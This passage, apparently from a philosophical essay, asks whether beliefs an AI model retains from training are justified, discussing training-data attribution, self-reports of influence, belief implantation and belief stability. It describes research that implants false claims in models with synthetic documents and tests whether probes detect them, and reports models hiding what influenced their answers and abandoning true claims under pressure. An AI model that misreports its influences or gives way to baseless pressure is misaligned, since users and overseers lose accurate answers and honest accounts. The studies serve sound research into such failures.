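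Preservationists could say that a policy that was justified when adopted stays justified unless a defeater arises. Ferrero's account is similar, but he makes keeping the policy depend on whether people still take it to be warranted. A policy's past success supports it only for similar goals and situations. If the hospital adopted the model when 5% of its patients had kidney disease, the test results never supported using it for a population where 40% do. The preservationist must either count the change as a defeater or say that the original justification never covered the new population.

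Conservatism is more plausible for policies than for beliefs. The trouble and expense of changing a policy can be a reason to keep it, but the difficulty of changing a belief doesn't make it more likely to be true. For example, doctors may have learned to work with a model's advice, and a new policy could disrupt that for months. Bratman also defends a stronger principle for intentions, that it is irrational to abandon an intention while confident that one's grounds adequately support it. Ferrero objects that this would forbid switching between two equally good options even when the earlier choice had made no difference to their merits. He thinks people may switch in that case, though constant switching could be inefficient. That seems right for a hospital choosing between equally good models, since the only reason to keep the existing one is the trouble and expense of replacing it.

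On the present-state view, the hospital should judge the policy by its current evidence about how well the policy serves its current goal. Old test results count only as evidence of how the policy will perform now. This suits policies well, because what matters is their performance from now on. As with conflicting beliefs, the view can also give grounds for criticizing a system whose notes record the withdrawal while its policy still recommends A, provided that the system's goal is to follow current guidelines. But if the system has no notice of the withdrawal and no record of its results, its present state may contain no evidence that the policy has stopped working.

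## Whether the grounds of a stored belief can be recovered after training

A model's training data may show that its advice is out of date even when nothing in its present state does. Suppose an engineer could trace the belief that A is the first treatment for C to the documents behind it, and found the withdrawn guideline among them. The main practical objection to reason maintenance was that the company would have to discard nearly everything in the parameters. If engineers could recover grounds in this way, the company could require reasons for what its model keeps without discarding so much. If nobody can recover them, the views that don't require them become more attractive. Preservationism gains least, because anyone who applies it still has to know whether the belief was justified when the model acquired it. The present-state view and the view that only the model's users need a justification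 don't depend on the belief's origin.

### How influence functions work

Training-data attribution means estimating which training examples produced or support a given output. The most direct method is to train the model again without one document and see whether the answer changes, but that takes a new training run for every document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

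I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Here z is a training document, z′ is the query (a question together with the model's answer), θ* stands for the finished parameters, and L is the error, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the query gradient, ∇L(θ*, z′). It lists how the error on the answer would change if each parameter moved slightly.
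2. Compute the same gradient for the training document, ∇L(θ*, z).
3. Multiply the document's gradient by H⁻¹, the inverse of the curvature of the average training error. This estimates how far the parameters would shift without the document. They shift further in directions that the other documents hardly constrain.
4. Multiply the result by the query gradient. A positive score means that removing the document would raise the error on the answer, so the document favoured that answer.

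A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates this. θ is its estimate of the share of documents that name A as the first treatment. Six of its ten training documents name A (value 1) and four name B (value 0). If the error on each document is (θ − value)²/2, the best θ is 0.6. The gradient is θ − value, which is −0.4 for both a document naming A and the answer "A". The curvature is 1, so the document's influence on that answer is (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16. Dividing by the ten documents gives an estimated rise of 0.016 in the error on the answer "A" if the engineer removes one document naming A. Removing it moves θ to 5/9 and raises that error by about 0.019, so the estimate is fairly good.

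The estimate is much less accurate for groups of documents. Suppose all six documents that name A copied the guideline. Their separate estimates add up to a rise of 0.096 in the error, but removing all six would move θ to 0 and raise the error by 0.42. When many pages repeat a guideline, each page can therefore seem unimportant even when the belief depends completely on the guideline.

Sindlinger and colleagues list further problems. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers rarely train a network that far, and the usual mathematical repairs change what the formula estimates. Retraining with different random choices can also change the result the formula is supposed to predict. H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate H.

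### Documents that cause an answer and documents that support it

Here, a document causes an answer if removing it from training would change the answer, and supports the answer if the answer follows from its contents. The guideline may do both. A price list that mentions drug A hundreds of times might make the model more likely to write "drug A" without supporting any claim about C. A good trial report might support the claim even if it barely changed the model's parameters.

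Early work did not distinguish the training texts that state a fact from the texts that caused a model to learn it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the task of tracing a model's factual claims to particular training examples. As *TRAK* (2023) explains, the benchmark for this task assumes that a model learned each new fact from the texts that state it, and scores a method by whether it retrieves those texts.

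Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured separately whether a passage influenced a model's answer and whether it supported the fact in question. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, which contains 365 million web passages, and retrieved ten passages for each of about 5,400 facts. They compared TrackStar, their own influence-function method, with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, and with Gecko, which compares texts by meaning. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

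| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was much better than TrackStar at finding supporting passages, but much worse at finding passages that influenced the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage for that answer was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

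An extra training step shows what a passage would teach the model now, which may differ from what it taught originally. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early, so that by the end of training the passages responsible produce only very small gradients. This could make the best-established beliefs the hardest to trace. But influence and support aligned more closely as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models than in the one they studied.

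Retraining a model without certain sentences is a stricter test of whether its beliefs depend on them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mention only the rarer half. Accuracy on facts with enough coverage fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got only 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. Among the ten most influential sentences for each of those facts, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Both models were of GPT-2's type and each was trained once, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

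Other experiments that change the training data also show only a loose connection between the documents identified as relevant and what a model learns. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing documents relevant to a fact generally made models less likely to learn it but did not always stop them from learning it, and adding such documents did not guarantee that they would. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports a better result for influence functions on grammar. Retraining without the sentences they selected hurt accuracy more than retraining without random sentences. Sharing words with the test sentences was not enough to make a training sentence important. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

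Better estimates would not remove the difficulty these results create for the demand for reasons. In a reason maintenance system, a reason bears on whether the claim is true. If a model answers "Paris" partly because its training text mentions Paris so often, perfect attribution would reveal that frequency, but frequency is a poor reason to believe anything about capitals. Recovering the causes of a belief can therefore show that it never had grounds in the epistemologist's sense. Finding a supporting document by word search would not change how the model came to hold the belief, although the document could give the company its own reason to accept the claim.

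### Searching a known training corpus

Anyone with the complete training text can at least check what it contains. Chang and colleagues searched every passage their model had seen and released an online viewer of the influential ones. A search can also show that a fact has little support in the text. Sindlinger and colleagues checked 7,731 facts against their sample of Common Corpus, an open collection of freely licensed text. They found the two names in a fact together often enough to expect a model to learn it in only 601 cases. A hospital can't run such a search if the model's developer keeps the training data private.

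When a model is trained on real text, nobody knows for certain which document it learned a claim from. To avoid this problem, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine existing models further on these articles, then asked five short questions per article and tested whether a method could rank the right article among its top ten.

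Li and colleagues also made the task harder than ordinary search. For each article they wrote an "anti-document", which keeps the topic, the name and much of the wording but removes or alters the facts needed for the answers. They placed some questions inside a role-play or surrounded them with irrelevant text. Averaged over all models and types of question, the best existing search method put a correct source in the top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model they trained on known pairs of answers and sources did so 52.2% of the time.

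Even in this small closed collection, the better method missed nearly half the time. The score also counts a paraphrase of the article as a correct source, so it doesn't show which version the model learned from. Li and colleagues describe their task as ranking documents that support an answer, and leave the causal question to influence methods.

A miss rate this high limits what an unsuccessful search can show. Suppose an auditor has a credence of 0.5 that the medical model's claim came from the withdrawn guideline. Suppose also that the method lists the guideline 52.2% of the time if it is the source and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the guideline appears in the list, her credence should rise to

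(0.5 × 0.522) / (0.5 × 0.522 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

If it does not appear, her credence should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.478) / (0.5 × 0.478 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.35.

The 10% is invented, and the benchmark's figure may not hold for medical guidelines. But if the real rates are close to these, a company can't rule out bad sources for a belief just because a search finds none. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that, because methods can disagree, someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make about a model's data.

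### Recording sources during training

Developers can prepare for the question in advance. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset its own tag. The model learned every example in two forms, once normally and once with a trigger before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimised

L = L_std + β L_debug,

where L_std is the error on the normal examples, L_debug is the error on the tagged ones, and β sets the weight of the tagging task. Afterwards, a developer who adds the trigger gets an answer followed by the name of a dataset. Across five datasets, one of them used for reinforcement learning, two models with eight billion parameters named the right dataset about 96% of the time.

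It is less certain that the tags identify what caused the answers. A separate one-billion-parameter model trained to sort the finished answers by dataset scored about 98%, so high accuracy is possible just by recognising what each dataset's answers are like. In response, Mo and colleagues converted two of the datasets to multiple choice, with single-letter answers. The outside methods failed badly, while the tagged models kept most of their accuracy. Answer style therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the subject of a question may still indicate which dataset it came from.

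The tags would have limited use in the drug example. "Clinical guidelines" might be one dataset with thousands of documents, and its tag would not identify the guideline that the society withdrew. The model also has to learn the tags during training, so a company can't extract them from a finished model that was trained without them. It would have to train the model further on tagged data, if it still had the data.

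Mo and colleagues also trained their models to refuse questions associated with a dataset that the developer names in the prompt. The models refused nearly all questions from the named dataset and almost none from the others. This resembles retraction in a reason maintenance system, since withdrawing one source blocks the answers that depend on it. But the models learn to refuse whenever the tag matches, without checking whether another source would support the same answer.

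Some models learned a claim from another model's writing rather than from any document about the world. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), Liu, Yan and colleagues studied models trained on a stronger "teacher" model's reasoning. They compared each sentence's probability under the teacher with its probability under the smaller model before this training. A much higher probability under the teacher suggests that the sentence came from the teacher. If the medical model's claim about A came from a teacher, the company would have to repeat the search on the teacher's training data, which may belong to someone else.

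### Training a model to say what it used

A simpler approach would be to ask the model. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report which information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, affected their answers. They removed the information and asked the same question four more times. When the model had originally given the answer the information suggested, they counted the information as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as non-influential if the model gave it at least three times.

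A model can be wrong by hiding an influence or by claiming one that did not exist. Balanced accuracy takes both into account:

(share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited) / 2.

GPT-5.5 credited the user's suggestion in 55% of the cases where it mattered and in 23% of those where it did not. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was therefore (0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing. None of the eleven leading models scored higher, and nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it mattered.

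Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on the models' own answers, changing only the final statement about what the answer relied on so that it matched the removal test. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. A model trained instead to admit an influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the statement that the user reads. The training also has to cover several types of information, because models trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting other influences.

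When a medical system rereads its own notes, an engineer can test whether its advice depended on a note by removing the note and asking again. Training the system on the results can make its own reports of which notes it relied on fairly trustworthy. Extending this method to training documents is much harder, because removing a document means training the model again. Influence functions could estimate the results with less computation, but the model would then learn to repeat the errors in those estimates.

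A report that a model's answer relied on nothing in the prompt does not show that the answer is independent evidence. If the model agrees with a doctor, for example, both may have learned the opinion from the same guideline.

### What models learn about a source's standing

A model that learned less from bad sources would need less checking afterwards. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements of who each alias referred to, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random tag (the "reliable" one) marked statements that matched the answers, and another (the "unreliable" one) marked statements that did not. The model then trained on new tagged statements without questions, and learned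 slightly more from those with the reliable tag than from those with the unreliable one. However, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the alias's statement had a completely new tag than if it had the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

In this experiment, the model learned a tag's track record before it saw the new statements. Undercutting defeat often happens in the opposite order, when someone forms a belief and later learns that its source was bad. The medical model might learn about A from a leaflet and then learn that the leaflet's publisher invents its data, with no record to connect the two.

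A warning can fail to stop a model from believing a false claim even when the two appear in the same document. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact. In one version, every document began with a notice that the document had been inserted to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the belief only when the claim was egregiously false. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they used it and took in the claim anyway.

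A notice of this kind counts against the claim as well as the document, so it is a stronger defeater than an unexplained withdrawal. The case differs from forgotten defeat as philosophers usually describe it, because the model may never have treated the notice as bearing on the claim, whereas the woman with the boxes in her basement accepted her husband's remark and later forgot it. Preservationists can say that the model's belief was unjustified from the start, but its later answers may not reveal this. Recovering the document would also recover the notice, which is one of the better arguments for tracing sources. The finding comes from fine-tuning on text written to implant one claim, and a correction in ordinary training data might work better or worse.

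Placing the recovered source in the prompt may not help enough either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models received advice on multiple-choice questions from a source described as right 0% of the time, and they moved towards its answer when they should have moved away. Models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma's rate of adopting a misleading answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, while Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated reliability at similar rates. A company that traces a claim to a discredited source should therefore have people or ordinary software decide how to treat the claim, instead of naming the source in the prompt and relying on the model to adjust.

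### What a recovered source would license

If the company establishes that its model's belief about A came from the guideline, it can apply the withdrawal notice to that belief, which neither Frise's Brown nor the nurse with the forgotten source could do. The belief has lost its original support, and the company should stop relying on it until someone checks for other support. But the withdrawal only undercuts the belief, so the company can't conclude from this that A is the wrong treatment.

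Tracing the belief to a sales leaflet would not show that it is false, since a later trial may support the same claim. If the source is a genuine guideline that is six years old, knowing this mainly helps the auditor look for a newer version.

The relation the company needs to recover depends on what it wants to do. To decide whether to accept the claim, it needs supporting documents that are still current, and a word search of a good medical library may find them more easily than any study of the model. To predict which other beliefs a bad source has damaged, or whether removing the source and retraining would fix the problem, it needs to know which training documents caused the model's beliefs. Present methods are weakest at finding these causes, particularly when many documents repeat one another.

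Corrections create the same problem. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually edit a model with only a prompt and an answer, without indicating who is making the claim or on what evidence. If an engineer edits the medical model to recommend drug B, a later search of the training data may turn up only the old guideline for drug A. The engineer therefore has to log the edit and the evidence for it outside the model's parameters.

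## Whether a belief's persistence shows that it is well supported

A belief's persistence is evidence that it is well supported only if well-supported beliefs persist more often than unsupported ones. Suppose a company can't trace its model's belief about drug A to a source, but the model still recommends A after many doctors have challenged it. The company may take this as a sign that the belief has good grounds, but that inference depends on the same condition.

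Suppose that 70% of a model's beliefs are well supported, and that 90% of these survive a certain challenge. If 80% of the unsupported beliefs survive it too, the share of surviving beliefs that are well supported is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 0.72.

The share of well-supported beliefs is only about two percentage points higher among those that survive the challenge. If only 20% of the unsupported beliefs survived, that share would be 0.63/0.69, or about 91%.

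A model's fixed parameters keep good and bad beliefs alike, so lasting two years is no evidence for a belief. Persistence is informative only when something could have removed the belief, such as an argument, new text in the context or further training. A model that gives up a claim in one conversation will usually assert it again in the next, but further training can remove the claim from its parameters.

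### False beliefs that researchers implanted

To test whether unsupported beliefs persist, researchers need beliefs they know are unsupported. For *Believe It or Not*, researchers invented 24 false claims and implanted them in language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted older news or technical facts, and the most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and likely consequences.

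The researchers tried three methods of implanting a claim. The first was to state it in the model's standing instructions, using the most effective of 20 versions that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters so that the model links a subject to a new answer. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, textbooks and papers that treat the claim as true. For each claim, they generated 40,000 such documents and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

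A model might repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so the researchers measured what they call belief depth. They first tested whether the belief affected related tasks. For example, a model that had learned the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then tested whether the belief survived criticism, and used probes to check whether the model represented the claim internally the way it represents true claims.

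| Method | Use in related tasks | Survival under criticism | Standard probe reads the claim as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Usually, except for the most extreme claims | Often fails | Usually, except for the most extreme claims |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Often fails | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually, with less success on the most extreme claims | Usually, with less success on the most extreme claims | Usually, except for the most extreme claims |

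The standard probe could not predict which beliefs would last, because it also classified claims from the instructions as true, and the model abandoned those claims when they were criticized. The researchers therefore designed a stricter test for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims, added 20 that they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false on all but one subject at a time. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. But among the falsehoods implanted with synthetic documents, they missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier news.

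Those undetected claims are a real example of the problem Goldman raised for evidentialists. By this test, a false implanted belief and a genuine one look the same inside the model but differ in how they originated.

Questioning can sometimes distinguish an implanted claim from a model's other beliefs. When the researchers asked models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. The question probably worked because the invented documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text does. More careful writing could remove this clue, and a false claim from an ordinary sales leaflet might not have it at all.

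Getting models to identify the claim by telling them they had recently learned something false was much harder. A four-turn conversation with a second model could help them find it. But models mentioned the implanted claim about as often when the researchers told them the recent information was true. They seem to have been responding to the subject's prominence in their training, not to the claim's lack of support.

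### Persistence under argument

Models trained on the invented documents mostly kept their implanted beliefs when challenged directly. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions that the claim created, and the models often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world.

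This is a problem for Leite's view that being justified in a belief ordinarily means being able to defend it adequately. The models could defend the false claim in detail, but their supporting statements were also false. Leite could reply that such a defence is not adequate. But to apply his standard, someone would have to check the model's reasons independently, and its persistence in giving them would add no evidence that they are good.

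True beliefs can also give way. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for beliefs that a model protects because many of its other beliefs depend on them. People often keep such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. The researchers told models that the Earth is flat, the Moon landings were fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain and 2 + 2 = 5. After the models rejected these claims, the researchers tried to get the models to accept them.

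They told the model that it merely repeats training data it can't check, asked it to trust the user as a friend, used its earlier concessions against it and criticised the way it argued, but offered no evidence for the false claims. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while continuing to affirm the truth.

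All eight models in the first group, tested in October 2025, eventually gave way, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked before, but Sokol and colleagues still got each of these models to give way. Commonly, a model first conceded that it couldn't independently verify its own reasoning, then accepted that it couldn't reject the particular false claim either. It could instead have admitted that it had no answer to the argument and continued to affirm that 2 + 2 = 4.

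The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of five runs. They excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but a model could still have been playing along without saying so. They also didn't test people with the same arguments, so the results don't show that people would have done better.

These studies used different models and challenges, so we can't compare the survival rates of true and implanted beliefs across them. They do show that a model can keep a false belief about the temperature for baking a cake despite specific objections, and can give up correct answers to simple arithmetic under pressure that has no bearing on whether they are true. Until someone measures both survival rates under the same challenge, a company has little reason to treat resistance to argument as evidence for its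 model's belief about A.

These results weaken the evidential case for conservatism but do not refute McGrath's version, which concerns what a believer can rationally do with the information it has. They lend more support to the view that only people can be justified, because a hospital can compare the model's advice with current guidelines without arguing with the model.

### When a model reconsiders by itself

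Having a model think longer before answering may not remove its unsupported beliefs. *Believe It or Not* tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length. Its implanted beliefs did not consistently weaken as it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text). Its position changed between the start and end of its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, its reasoning included the common recommendation of 350°F for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F.

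The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question their own factual beliefs. Longer reasoning might therefore work better in a model trained to do so.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested more generally whether reasoning tends to favour a model's initial opinion. They used a requirement of Bayesian updating called the martingale property:

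E[Δb | b₀ = p] = 0.

Here b₀ is the initial credence, Δb is the change in credence after reasoning, and E is the average. The formula requires the average change to be zero for every initial credence p. A doctor who expects to be more confident after an hour's thought should already be more confident. She may change her mind during that hour, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction from her present credence.

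He and colleagues fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b₀ + ε,

where β₀ is a constant, ε is the remaining error and β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that higher initial credences tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones. Suppose β₁ is 0.10 and β₀ is −0.05. On average, a model that starts with a credence of 0.8 will then increase it by 0.03, while one that starts at 0.2 will lower it by 0.03. Both become more confident in the side that they already favoured.

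They tested six models on forecasting questions, disputed questions from an online forum and decisions about accepting papers at an academic conference. GPT-4o estimated each model's credence from its written reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for disputed questions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special instructions.

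Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates probably don't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimated an initial credence by chance, the next estimate would tend to be lower, which would push the score down. However, a positive score doesn't show whether the initial or the final credence is wrong, because a model that starts too cautiously and then reasons well could also become predictably more confident.

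He and colleagues found some evidence against that favourable explanation. Across the forecasting tests, settings with scores further from zero also tended to have less accurate predictions. The researchers did not establish the same relationship for paper decisions, where the accepted answer depends on human judgements that may be unreliable.

In forecasting, they also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides. None of the 18 scores from these debates differed significantly from zero. Debate may therefore reduce the tendency to favour an initial answer, or the measurements may have been too imprecise to detect that tendency. Many of the debate scores on the paper decisions, however, were still significantly positive.

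He et al. call this tendency "belief entrenchment", which is different from the AGM theory's ranking of which beliefs to give up first. Belief entrenchment makes a model's reconsideration weak evidence for what it already believes. If the medical model reconsiders drug A without checking a new source and becomes more confident, the added confidence may come from its earlier opinion. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025 and studied only internal reasoning, so they don't show how current models respond when they find new evidence.

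### Persistence when the context changes

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb developed a theory in which a belief must be stable as well as probable. A belief P is stable if

Pr(P | x) > t

for every other claim x that the believer does not disbelieve. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief. The claims that the believer does not disbelieve include those on which it has no view.

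Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this requirement into a score. The stability of P is the share of those other claims that leave its probability above t:

γ(P) = (number of claims x with Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of claims x).

Suppose t is 0.5 and the medical model considers five claims alongside its belief that A is the first treatment for C. It accepts four, including the claim that A comes as a tablet, and each leaves the probability of its belief above 0.5. It has no view on the fifth, that the society has withdrawn the guideline. If learning this would lower the probability to 0.4, the belief's stability is 4/5, or 0.8.

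Suppose the model wrongly rejects the claim that the society has withdrawn the guideline. The calculation leaves out claims that the model disbelieves, so this mistake makes the model's belief more stable, raising its score to 4/4, or 1. A belief about A that came from a sales leaflet rather than the guideline could also score 1, because news of the withdrawal wouldn't affect it.

Dies and colleagues accept that a wrong belief can be highly stable, and they do not recommend training models to maximise the score. The score depends on how beliefs fit together, so it has the same limit as the accuracy argument for coherence. But it can still help predict which beliefs will change.

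Researchers tested 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Probes estimated the probability of each claim, alone and in sentences of the form "Given x, P". Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. These differences also depend on which other claims the researchers included, so they don't show that medical beliefs are less stable in general.

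The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a user challenge each belief three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were typically only about one to three percentage points, and 24 of the 36 confidence intervals included zero. The measure counted movement in either direction, including when a model became more confident after a challenge.

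An earlier study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), placed 100 statements before a question about a true claim. The statements gave no reason to abandon belief in the claim. Some were about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The study counted how often 21 models stopped accepting true claims that they had accepted without the added statements.

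| Type of added statement | City claims no longer accepted | Word claims no longer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names, modelled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented names, modelled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fiction, true or false within the story | 27% | 34% |
| Fiction, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

These figures are medians across the models. The unfamiliar statements generally caused more retractions than the familiar ones, although neither gave the models evidence about real cities or words. Choosing "neither true nor false" counted as a retraction, so a model could retract a claim without calling it false. Some of the effect may therefore come from models becoming more likely to choose that answer after reading about things that don't exist.

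Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which fewer than 8% of true claims changed status. This version changed the labels used to train the probes and did not give the models the added statements to read, so it doesn't show what a model represents internally while reading them. The result is therefore not evidence that the models kept their beliefs internally while changing their answers.

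In an exploratory analysis of the claims that models abandoned, the researchers found recurring groups of rare concepts, technical terms and medical claims that need qualification. Familiarity makes the added text less disruptive, and this finding suggests that it may also protect the belief itself. If so, a model may keep the belief about A because thousands of pages repeated the guideline. It might more easily abandon a sound but rarely mentioned exception for patients with kidney disease.

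Longer interactions can change a model's stated views too. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The two models can't be ranked by these figures because the tasks were different. In tasks where choosing a tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed along with their stated views.

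It may be reasonable for a system to change its view after reading an opposing argument, especially on a moral or political question. Neither percentage measures how much of the shift was warranted. Still, the figures make it risky to assume that a medical system will act on the same beliefs at the end of a long session as at the start, even though its parameters have not changed.

For preservationists, such changes raise the same difficulty as failed recall. The parameters may have kept the belief that Surat is in India, but the model no longer affirms it in the new context. Calling the belief justified because memory has preserved it doesn't help the user judge the answer on the screen. Proponents of the present-state view can assess the whole system, including its context, and criticise it for abandoning a true claim after reading irrelevant statements. They can also approve of a change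 when the added text is a genuine withdrawal notice, whereas judging the model by how long it keeps its belief would wrongly count that change against it.

### Persistence under editing and further training

In a 2024 editing experiment by Hase and colleagues, a model's beliefs persisted after the facts they depended on had changed. The researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters and compared its answers after an edit with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which served as a standard for what else the model should believe once it had accepted the new fact. Before the edit, the model answered 97% of questions about related facts correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy on the related facts that should have changed fell to 1%.

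The edit had changed one answer without updating what followed from it. In the medical example, an engineer might edit the model to recommend drug B and find that it still recommends that the pharmacy stock A for patients with C. That advice would have persisted because the edit didn't reach it, not because it was still supported.

Such a small model can't show what editing achieves in current systems, but AlphaEdit, a later method, had similar trouble in *Believe It or Not*. It often implanted one part of a claim without producing a coherent set of related beliefs. Editing many wordings of each fact brought no consistent improvement. The method links a subject to an object, which suits a short fact such as a country's capital better than a story with several connected parts.

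Synthetic documents were much more effective at changing related beliefs. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that fitted the implanted claims, although the synthetic documents were all in English. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for questions about consequences.

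This improvement is not directly comparable with the fall from 97% to 1%, because the researchers had no ideal Bayesian answers for their 24 claims. The invented documents also described some of the claims' consequences, so the models may have learned part of the wider change from the text instead of inferring it from the central claim.

The training had to replace many beliefs that the models already held, such as the usual temperature for baking cakes. The models generally began to believe the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted how well the training worked, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation on most measures. Models adopted plausible claims easily, while claims that contradicted basic science needed more documents and remained easier to dislodge. Models also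 treated some of these claims inconsistently. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Resistance to further training is therefore the best evidence here for a presumption in favour of retained beliefs. A model's belief in the correct law of gravity probably resists replacement because much of what the model has learned fits that law. Many of the sources for this learning are independent and accurate, so this persistent belief is also well supported. A conservative could reasonably give it more protection than an isolated claim about a recent event.

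But training can make a belief hard to change without giving it good support. If thousands of pages copied the guideline for drug A, the model may have learned a strong, well-connected belief from a single source. Correcting that belief could then be hard for the same reason that teaching the model a false law of gravity is hard. The researchers measured how much training it took to implant false claims, but not true ones, so their results don't show whether true corrections would be easier to teach.

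The editing results favor reason maintenance most, because it records which other beliefs depend on the one being corrected. Without such records, an engineer who corrects the central claim has to find the dependent beliefs separately, and their persistence after the correction doesn't show whether they should be kept.

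## How a system's knowledge, world model and policy can be audited again

A re-audit examines again, after training, what a system believes, how it models the world and how it acts. A company that doubts its model's belief about drug A, for example, has to test that belief, and whatever depends on it, against the world as it is now. An auditor can check single beliefs by asking the system questions and looking up the answers. To check a world model, she has to test whether the system's answers could all be true together. A policy may look sound until she finds a situation where it fails.

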